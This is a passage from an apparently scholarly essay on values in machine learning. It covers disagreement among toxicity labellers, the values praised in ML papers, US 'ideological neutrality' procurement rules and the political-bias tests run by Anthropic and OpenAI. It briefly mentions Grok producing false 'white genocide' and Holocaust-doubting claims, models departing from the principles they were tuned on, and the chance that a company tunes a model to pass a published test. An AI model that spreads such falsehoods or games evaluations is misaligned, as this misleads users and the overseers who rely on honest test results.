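| Same insult, reworded | fine | fine | fine | fine | toxic | fine |
| Football result | fine | fine | toxic | fine | fine | fine |

E belongs to the group the insult targets and recognises it both times. C clicked the wrong button. The last column would be the same if E's labels had also been mistakes.

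In practice, different workers see different posts. Suppose that a share *q* of all labellers recognise the insult and everyone else thinks it is fine. If five labellers chosen at random judge each post, the chance that at least three of them recognise the insult is

10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵.

When *q* is 0.2, a fifth of the judgements are "toxic", but only about 6 per cent of these posts get that label, and a program trained on the labels may well treat those few as noise. Hiring more people makes the problem worse. With eleven labellers per post, only about 1 per cent of the posts are labelled "toxic".

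The same formula also gives a good reason for voting. If each post has a right answer and each labeller independently gets it wrong a fifth of the time, a majority of five will be wrong only 6 per cent of the time. Voting therefore removes careless mistakes and consistent minority judgements equally well, and nobody can tell from the merged labels which it has removed. A developer who relies on voting has to assume that most disagreement is error. This background assumption is safe for handwritten digits, and researchers have tested whether it is also safe for toxic language.

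### What labellers' beliefs predict

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 online posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were everyday remarks in African American English, and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at any group. The raters also answered questions about their politics and seven attitudes, including "racist beliefs", which covers denying racial inequality and resenting minorities. The table gives correlations with ratings of the five anti-Black posts.

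| Rater's attitude | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |

A correlation of −0.57 means that scores on the racist-beliefs scale account for about a third of the variation in offensiveness ratings. Race made less difference. Black raters gave these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters gave them 3.59.

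The strongest correlations are not very surprising. One of the posts played down anti-Black racism, which is close to the kind of opinion the scale measures, and people seldom take offence at a statement they agree with. Sap and colleagues also asked for personal reactions, whereas labellers for many datasets follow detailed definitions, which may reduce disagreement. Even so, the results make it hard to treat disagreement about such posts as random error. They are firmer evidence that contextual values can affect data than the disputed result of the immigration experiment, although these raters were saying what offended them, while the immigration teams were estimating a quantity.

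The results for African American English were much weaker. Ratings of how racist the posts were had a correlation of only 0.09 with the raters' racist beliefs, and Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives found the posts in African American English somewhat more offensive and more racist. Some of those posts also contained swearing, which conservatives had disliked more in the first study, so the dialect may not be the whole explanation.

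Sap and colleagues then ran what they describe as a pilot study of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings given by people high in racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those given by people low in them. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Whose judgements the datasets match

Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, asked a similar question about people around the world. They took 300 everyday actions from a dataset on social acceptability and 300 statements from a hate speech dataset, and asked volunteers to judge them on a website that people use to learn about themselves. By May 2023, 1,096 people from 87 countries had made 16,299 judgements. Santy and colleagues averaged each group's judgements of each item and correlated the averages with the original labels.

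For social acceptability, the correlation was 0.76 for people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, 0.54 for those from African and Islamic countries and 0.45 for those from Latin America. For hate speech, it was 0.70 for native English speakers and 0.46 for everyone else. The original labellers of both datasets were mostly white women, largely from the United States for one and Britain for the other. Santy and colleagues conclude that a dataset's labels reflect a social position, which they call its positionality, and that this position resembles that of its labellers.

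Some results don't fit a simple Western pattern. People from the East Asian countries grouped as "Confucian" matched the social acceptability labels at 0.75, almost as well as English speakers did. Perspective API's hate speech ratings matched those of white volunteers less closely than those of any other ethnic group.

The different group sizes probably also exaggerate the gaps. People from English-speaking countries made about 28 judgements of each action, while people from Latin America made fewer than one on average. An average of 28 opinions varies less by chance than a single opinion, so it will correlate better with almost any set of labels. If only one English speaker had judged each action, their correlation of 0.76 would have been about 0.55, by a rough application of the standard correction. The difference between native English speakers and others on social acceptability, 0.76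 against 0.62, is based on far more judgements, and the same correction shrinks it only from 0.14 to about 0.09.

Averages can also misrepresent the people in a group, as Santy and colleagues acknowledge. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement about social acceptability was 0.51 among people from English-speaking countries and 0.20 among people from African and Islamic countries. Non-binary volunteers gave one action, telling a woman what to do, an average rating of −0.33, which counted as "It's okay", with a variance of 4.33. Three people who answered −2, −1 and 2 would produce exactly these figures, although none of them would have chosen "It's okay".

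### Asking labellers where they stand

Developers can avoid some of these problems by keeping the labels separate. They can train a program to predict the spread of answers, for example that a fifth of labellers would call the coded insult toxic, or to predict each labeller's answers separately. Arzberger and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 that supports keeping disagreement, including Fazelpour and Fleisher's argument that dissenters often notice problems the majority overlooks. The spread of answers shows how large a minority is, but not who belongs to it or why they disagree.

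Arzberger and colleagues asked 30 workers to judge the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for beauty products. The workers first described how their ethnicity, gender and ability had affected their lives. After rating each advertisement, they highlighted the passages that mattered to them, tagged each passage with the parts of their identity that had influenced their judgement, and explained why. Five of them later gave interviews.

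Some workers had second thoughts. One had rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that it asked for native English speakers and so would exclude fluent bilingual people. Others admitted that they knew little about disability or the experiences of ethnic minorities. But every worker answered the identity questions, so the design cannot show whether workers changed their minds because they thought about identity or just because they read the text twice.

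The records of people's positions were also imperfect. One woman explained that the beauty advertisement excluded people on low incomes, but tagged the passage "gender". One man wrote only "Women" as his explanation. Some workers found it uncomfortable to discuss their privileges or recall painful experiences. The task took 32 minutes on average at £9 an hour, so each text cost about £2.40, which would be expensive for a dataset of 100,000 posts. Arzberger and colleagues suggest saving the method for high-stakes or morally complex judgements.

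### What machine learning papers praise

Labels also determine which programs count as successful, because researchers compare programs on shared test sets called benchmarks. In the example with four posts, a program that missed both coded insults would score 100 per cent, and one that always matched E's labels would score 50 per cent.

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined what the field rewards. The team included Ravit Dotan, the philosopher who drew on the no-free-lunch theorems. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and noted every quality presented as desirable. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values.

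| Feature | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Praises performance | 96% |
| Praises generalisation | 89% |
| Praises building on past work | 88% |
| Praises quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Praises efficiency | 84% |
| Praises novelty | 77% |
| Connects the project to a social need and gives some justification | 15% |
| Mentions possible negative effects | 2% |

None of the papers mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. The share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24 per cent in the earlier two years to 55 per cent in the later two.

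Most of the leading values, such as generalisation and quantitative evidence, are not contextual values in Longino's sense. They are close to the standards on Kuhn's list, and a defender of the value-free ideal would want scientists to praise them. Birhane and colleagues reply that the usual ways of measuring these qualities have social consequences. Performance usually means the average number of correct answers, with every case counting equally, so a program can do badly on a small group and still get a high score. Researchers also tend to assume that each case has one true label. The criticism of this assumption is convincing for labels of toxic language but weaker for labels of digits.

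Birhane and colleagues also argue that the leading values favour people who are already powerful. Of the papers that praised efficiency, only 15 per cent valued needing few resources. Efficiency more often meant being able to build something larger, which helps whoever can afford the most computers. In Ward's terms, this shows that the choice affects people's interests, but not that anyone was motivated by a wish to help large companies.

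The count itself consists of labels assigned by coders. Pairs of coders independently read 40 per cent of the papers and reached only moderate agreement about which values each paper contained (0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Earlier versions of the work also had somewhat different results. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) cites a figure of 87 per cent for performance, and Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), lists 67 values instead of 59. Performance came first each time, so the ranking is more reliable than any exact percentage.

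A later count covered far more papers in less depth. Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, used word lists to look for ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. AI fields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalisability and novelty, much as Birhane's team had found. Researchers in human-computer interaction and in the ethics of computing wrote less about novelty and efficiency and more about openness. The values stressed in AI are therefore not inevitable in computer science. Jiang and colleagues do not report percentages directly comparable with the earlier ones.

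The figure for negative effects describes papers from 2019 and before, and the rules have changed since. NeurIPS now gives authors a checklist, reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), on which they state whether they discuss both positive and negative effects on society. They may answer no if they explain why. *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (2026) answers no because the work is theoretical and any effect would be indirect. Authors therefore have to consider the question, but they can do so after finishing the research.

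### When a method favours a value

A method can also affect values once it is in use, whatever researchers' reasons for choosing it. Ratti and Russo argue in *Science and Values* that philosophers have concentrated on how values influence science and neglected how science promotes values. They say "promote" rather than "cause" because people can still resist.

Ratti and Russo's main example from machine learning is the prediction of reoffending. Some people think that judges should punish offenders as much as they deserve, and others think that punishment should prevent future crimes. A program that predicts crimes is useful for the second aim but can't show what anyone deserves. Ratti and Russo argue that a court that adopts such a program has already framed sentencing as crime control, even if the data are unbiased and the developers have no view about punishment. People who then ask whether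 the program is better than a judge are asking only whether it predicts better.

The argument concerns the aims of the tools rather than observed changes in how judges think. A judge could base the sentence on the offence and use the score only to decide who gets help. But the tools still carry a risk that more accurate predictions wouldn't remove, and toxicity labels carry a similar one. A platform whose software requires one label per post has a reason to apply one standard of offensiveness to all its users, even if nobody there believes that only one standard exists.

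### Which label to use

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Bias to Positionality* that calling something "biased" involves an unstated "relative to". Naming the labellers' position supplies the missing standard, but it doesn't tell a developer which label to use. People who score high on racist beliefs also judge certain posts consistently. Where they are a minority, a majority vote will usually remove their judgements, but a developer who keeps every minority's judgements has to keep theirs too.

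A developer might give E's label more weight for two reasons. The first is that E may know more, because people have used the insult against her. Standpoint theory describes this kind of advantage, and the developer can check it by finding out how people use the phrase. The second reason is moral: E's group is harmed if the filter misses the insult. This would apply even if all five labellers understood the phrase equally well.

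Neither reason makes a group's judgements infallible, and Haraway warned against treating subordinate views as if they were. One Black woman objected that the beauty advertisement in the study by Arzberger and colleagues treated skin that isn't white as inferior. Another wrote that its promise of "flawless fairness" made her feel good, because she was unhappy with her skin. Deferring to Black women would therefore not produce a label. On Haraway's view, both women's judgements should be open to question, but neither woman saw the other's explanation or had a chance to answer it, so the study's method lacks the exchange of criticism that Longino's conditions require.

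A developer could also follow Jeffrey's advice about probabilities and leave the decision to someone else. The program might report that 20 per cent of labellers would call a post toxic, including nearly everyone in the group the post mentions. People can check that factual claim whatever their politics, although somebody still has to choose which groups to report. But a moderator must either hide the post or leave it up, and the right choice depends partly on what the site is for. A support forum for E's group might hide the post on her word alone, while an archive of political propaganda might keep it even if all five labellers called it toxic.

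## Language models presented as neutral

A moderator deciding whether to hide a post can consider what the site is for, but a chatbot's maker has no such guide because people use chatbots for almost everything. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to reply to whatever someone types. The same model may help a pupil with an essay, an official with a report on immigration and a voter who is unsure about abortion. Governments and companies often want such a system to be neutral, but several kinds of behaviour could count as neutral.

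Suppose a user asks a language model whether the government should raise the minimum wage. The model could decline to answer, argue both sides at equal length, or report what most economists or most voters think. It could also adapt to each user's apparent politics, which would apply the same rule to everyone but give them different answers. No fact about wages shows which of these responses is neutral. Even arguing both sides at equal length requires someone to decide that there are two sides, and people who want to abolish the minimum wage or have the state guarantee everyone a job might feel left out.

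### The American rules on "ideological neutrality"

The best-known official demand for neutrality is *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires truthful answers to factual questions and an admission of uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan tools, and developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

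One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. Anyone who values accuracy can object to that, whatever their politics. But the order also names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a dogma, and counts the use of concepts such as unconscious bias, systemic racism and intersectionality as part of it. Some of these concepts involve factual claims. For example, nobody could accurately explain the rejections in Huang and colleagues' invented hiring data without considering race and gender together. A developer who avoided intersectionality to satisfy the neutrality principle might therefore violate the truth-seeking one. The order names no dogma of the political right. Its defenders could reply that it lists errors people had seen, but the choice of which errors to list plainly depended in part on a contextual value.

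That December, the White House budget director issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), guidance that restated the neutrality principle without the reference to diversity. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, user guides and a way to report violations. Agencies may also ask for the instructions a vendor gives its model and for the results of bias tests. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

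In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objected that vendors could evaluate their own products and that agencies had to change existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok's main example was Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Agencies kept using it after civil society groups, including Hickok's own, complained that it had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and had cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll.

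The rules have since diverged. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* notes that the June 2026 draft was stricter about unbiased AI than the March one. The final version is milder. It drops the ban on partisan judgments and asks for "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October, and formal rulemaking will follow. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on 20 October the Pentagon reminded its buyers that the White House principles are mandatory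 and gave them contract language to adapt.

In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman calls the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, says in the same piece that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

### How two companies test for balance

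Vought's guidance suggests testing models with pairs of prompts on political topics. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had published such a test a month earlier. It gives a model two requests on one topic from opposing sides. In the example in eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks for an argument that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, strengthens American healthcare, and the other asks for an argument that the law weakens it. A model that writes three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other does badly. The test has 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. It also measures how often a model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses.

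In November 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed on 94 per cent of pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 scored 96, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Grok's high score is compatible with Hickok's complaint, whether or not Hickok's examples come from the same version. The test compares two replies with each other and not with the facts, so a model can argue both sides of a healthcare law equally well and still make unprompted false claims about South Africa.

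In October 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, which describes a set of prompts meant to resemble what people really ask, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. According to AiNews' *OpenAI reports 30% reduction in political bias with GPT-5*, OpenAI wrote a reference answer for each prompt, following its own published rules for its models. A grader then looked for five kinds of bias: belittling the user's view, amplifying it, stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

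By this measure GPT-5 showed about 30 per cent less bias than earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies showed any political bias. That figure is low partly because most replies are about non-political subjects such as recipes and spreadsheets.

| Choice | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 150 political topics, combined with common writing tasks | Questions meant to match real use, at first in US English |
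| Sides | Two opposed requests | Five wordings, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative |
| What counts as balance | Equal depth, engagement and quality | Absence of five kinds of bias, guided by OpenAI's reference answers |
| Grader | Claude, with GPT-5 as a partial check | A language model |

Evidence cannot settle most of these choices. Both companies placed opinions on the American left-right spectrum, so views that neither side holds go untested. They also had to decide which questions have two reasonable sides. Treating both sides evenly on whether vaccines cause autism would mean defending a false claim as strongly as a true one. A century ago, it would have seemed natural in many countries to treat whether women should vote as a question with two reasonable sides.

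Even the idea of balance is open to dispute. When Anthropic regraded 250 prompts with GPT-5, the two sets of grades differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Whether such a pair should pass depends on whether balance means a polite tone or equal help. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

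In Ward's terms, a social value can both motivate and justify these tests, since the companies want to treat users with opposing politics fairly. That is a decent reason to run them, but it means a high score shows that a model meets one company's standard of fairness, not that it has no political leaning.

### Whose opinions come out?

Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that makers present their language models as having no position of their own, apart from some bias that engineers can reduce. This is a little unfair to Anthropic, which did not claim to have reached neutrality. But talk of reducing bias does suggest that a model without any is possible, and research on models' opinions has not found one.

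In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers with American opinion polls. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* quotes Santurkar's conclusion that some models often expressed the dominant view of certain groups and underrepresented others. The models her team tested are now several generations old. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports a later study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models sound more neutral, and users trusted those answers more.

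Users' perceptions are good evidence about trust but weaker evidence about slant, because people may see a slant in an accurate answer they dislike or miss one they share. The second half of Hall's result is more revealing, because a leaning that disappears after a small change in wording is not much like a person's political conviction. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Bartol Bućan and colleagues in which the framing of a request explained about 90 per cent of the variation in models' answers to a political questionnaire. It therefore makes little sense to ask what a model's opinion is without specifying the prompt and the product.

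### Neuman's view from everywhere

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, explores whether a language model might represent everyone because it can express so many opinions. He begins with the philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to choose principles of justice as if they did not know their own class, race, sex or talents. Real people cannot forget these things, and critics have objected that someone who tries to forget race may also forget what racism does. A language model has no class or childhood to forget, but its training text includes the arguments of rich and poor, religious and secular. Neuman suggests that a model might approach the impartiality Rawls wanted by accumulating identities instead of removing them.

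Neuman leaves open why a model might sound impartial. It might reason impartially, but it might also be averaging its training text, repeating the outlook of educated English-speaking institutions, or using the inclusive language that its later training rewarded. He proposes experiments to distinguish these explanations. For example, a researcher could describe a society of three invented groups, the Orins, Belans and Taves, specify each group's income and health, and ask the model to choose a policy. If replacing only the invented names with familiar ones changes the choice, the model is responding to associations with the names.

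Impartiality between people would still leave open which principle to apply. Neuman makes this point through the economist John Harsanyi, and a small example shows why. Suppose one policy gives nine people a welfare of 10 and a tenth person a welfare of 1, while another gives all ten people 8. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten can expect

(9 × 10 + 1) / 10 = 9.1

from the first policy and 8 from the second. If they want the highest expected welfare, they should choose the unequal policy. If they care most about the worst position, as Rawls did, they should choose the equal one. Neither chooser favours any particular person, so a model that perfectly ignored identity would still need a principle that people dispute.

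Haraway rejected the view from everywhere as another god trick, and warned against "holisms built out of summing and subsuming parts". Whoever adds positions together has to decide how much each one counts. The objection applies well to training text. Wealthy and literate people write more of it, and outsiders often write the descriptions of marginalised groups. Neuman concedes this and accepts that there is no neutral way to reweight the text, since someone would have to choose whether to weight voices by population, vulnerability or past exclusion.

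The more modest claim that a model can help people find arguments they would not have thought of is still quite plausible. Neuman gives models only an advisory role and insists that affected people must be able to correct what a model attributes to them. He compares the alternative, a government that asks a model what a community would say, to ventriloquism. Haraway hoped that people could learn to "see together without claiming to be another", and a model that makes that easier would not be a god trick unless a government treated its summary as the community's own view.

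### A position built up in layers

Murray-Rust and colleagues conclude that a model speaks from somewhere. Even if all human writing did amount to a view from everywhere, a developer takes a particular sample of it, pays particular people to rate the answers and follows a particular set of rules. They describe the resulting position as a series of layers, each of which builds on the one before:

- *The corpus*, the text from which the model learns.
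- *Tuning*, the later training that rewards some kinds of answer over others.
- *The system prompt*, instructions that a company adds before the user's message and usually keeps hidden.
- *The application*, the product around the model, such as a search tool or a legal assistant.
- *The conversation*, in which the user's own words steer the replies.

At every layer they distinguish the position of the people who made it, the behaviour those people intended and the behaviour that results. The distinction is useful because the three often differ. The builders of C4, a well-known corpus, wanted to remove harmful text, but their filter also removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people. In Ward's terms, a social value motivated the filter but doesn't explain all its effects, since it could have excluded those writers without anyone wanting it to.

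The other layers have similar gaps. Companies tune models to follow written principles, but the models often depart from them. A system prompt may give a model a persona while the underlying model's leanings persist. In an application, presenting an answer confidently can make people rely on it more, whether or not it is accurate.

Some developers choose a position openly. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, builds language models from text that the Māori community controls. But Murray-Rust and colleagues find that disclosure is usually lopsided. Researchers collect details about the low-paid workers who rate answers, but companies say little about the people who decide what a good answer is.

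This account explains more than the other two, but the word "somewhere" suggests a fixed position. If framing accounts for most of the variation in political answers, a model's answers are better described as covering a range of perspectives than as coming from a single one. The layers help to describe that range, including the perspective the answers reflect when nobody requests one. For most users that default matters more than the full range, because few people will think to ask for the same answer from five political perspectives.

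### Can a system that cannot answer for its claims have a position?

Haraway values a position because someone can be held to account for what they see from it. A chatbot can produce an apology or a justification on request, but it loses nothing if it was wrong. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept this and say that people believe models anyway, often more than they should. They also consider whether a concept that feminists developed for marginalised people should be applied to corporate software. They answer that feminists used it to explain why people believe some speakers too little, and that it can equally explain why people believe models too much.

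Haraway's essay suggests a further answer, because she applied the idea of position to instruments. She wrote about the camera of a spy satellite and hoped that people could learn to see faithfully from another's viewpoint "even when the other is our own machine". A satellite camera cannot take responsibility for anything, but it still has a position, since others can find out where it was, what it detects and what it misses, and its operators can take responsibility for where they pointed it. A language model can have a position in the same sense, provided that somebody takes responsibility for it.

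Accountability is harder to arrange for a language model than for a camera. Raters, engineers, the company that writes the system prompt and the user all affect a reply, and each can blame the others. Murray-Rust and colleagues place accountability in the whole arrangement of people and software, which could easily leave nobody answerable. It would be better to trace each complaint to whoever caused the problem. If a clinic's chatbot gives one-sided advice only because of the clinic's instructions, the clinic should answer for it. If the advice is the same under any instructions, the developer should. To find out which is the case, a critic has to be able to test the model without the clinic's instructions or read them.

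### Is it enough to publish a model's values?

Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that describes how Claude should behave, and OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. The executive order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results, so a company may build in a political judgement if users can readily see it. This is close to Haraway's view that the problem is hiding a position, not having one.

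Published values make criticism easier. A user who thinks Claude's answer on abortion was slanted can quote the constitution against it, which supplies something like the shared public standard that Longino's third condition requires. But the constitution states how Claude is intended to behave, and Claude may behave differently. Similarly, a primatologist could publish a plan to watch males and females equally and then mostly follow the biggest male. Altmann's rules made observers accountable by requiring them to record what they had done. The equivalent for a language model would be a log of what it does, with tests that outsiders choose and can repeat. Anthropic moved some way towards this by releasing its test, although a company can also tune its next model to do well on a published test.

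Longino's second condition, that criticism must be able to change what the community does, is harder to satisfy. Vought's guidance requires vendors to give users a way to report biased outputs, but Hickok points out that these reports usually go only to the vendor. Users can't see whether others have the same complaint, and the company that made the model decides whether the complaint has merit. Hickok wants public reporting and independent evaluation, without which a company can fully explain its values but never have to reconsider them.

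### If perfect neutrality is impossible

The computer scientist Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be fully neutral, because its data, design and users all bring in political leanings and because people disagree about what neutrality is. But they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they argue that developers should try to approximate it. A model could decline some requests, set out several reasonable views or disclose that an answer leans one way. Society could also keep a variety of models available, so that no single one shapes everybody's opinions.

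Defenders of the value-free ideal argue in the same way when they compare it to a hospital's aim of eliminating infections. But a hospital can count infections, and everyone agrees that fewer is better. People who disagree about what neutrality means may also disagree about whether a change made a model more neutral. If a model starts refusing questions about abortion, someone who wants it to stay out of politics will consider it more neutral, while someone who needed the arguments on both sides will consider it less neutral.

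Even-handedness avoids some of this difficulty because it is narrower than neutrality. People can check whether a model helps a supporter and an opponent of a healthcare law equally well without agreeing on what a perfectly neutral answer would be. The reason to want even-handedness is a social value, that a company should not use its product to tilt public debate. People on opposite sides of most issues can share that value, since neither side knows who will own the most popular model in ten years. The impossibility of perfect neutrality doesn't weaken this reason. It only makes it wrong for a company to describe an even-handed model as having no position.

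Accuracy should come before even-handedness on factual questions, and many political questions are partly factual. A model asked whether systemic racism exists could report how employers' rejection rates differ between applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, then explain why people who accept those figures still disagree about what to call them. That would be more useful than giving one paragraph to "yes" and one to "no".
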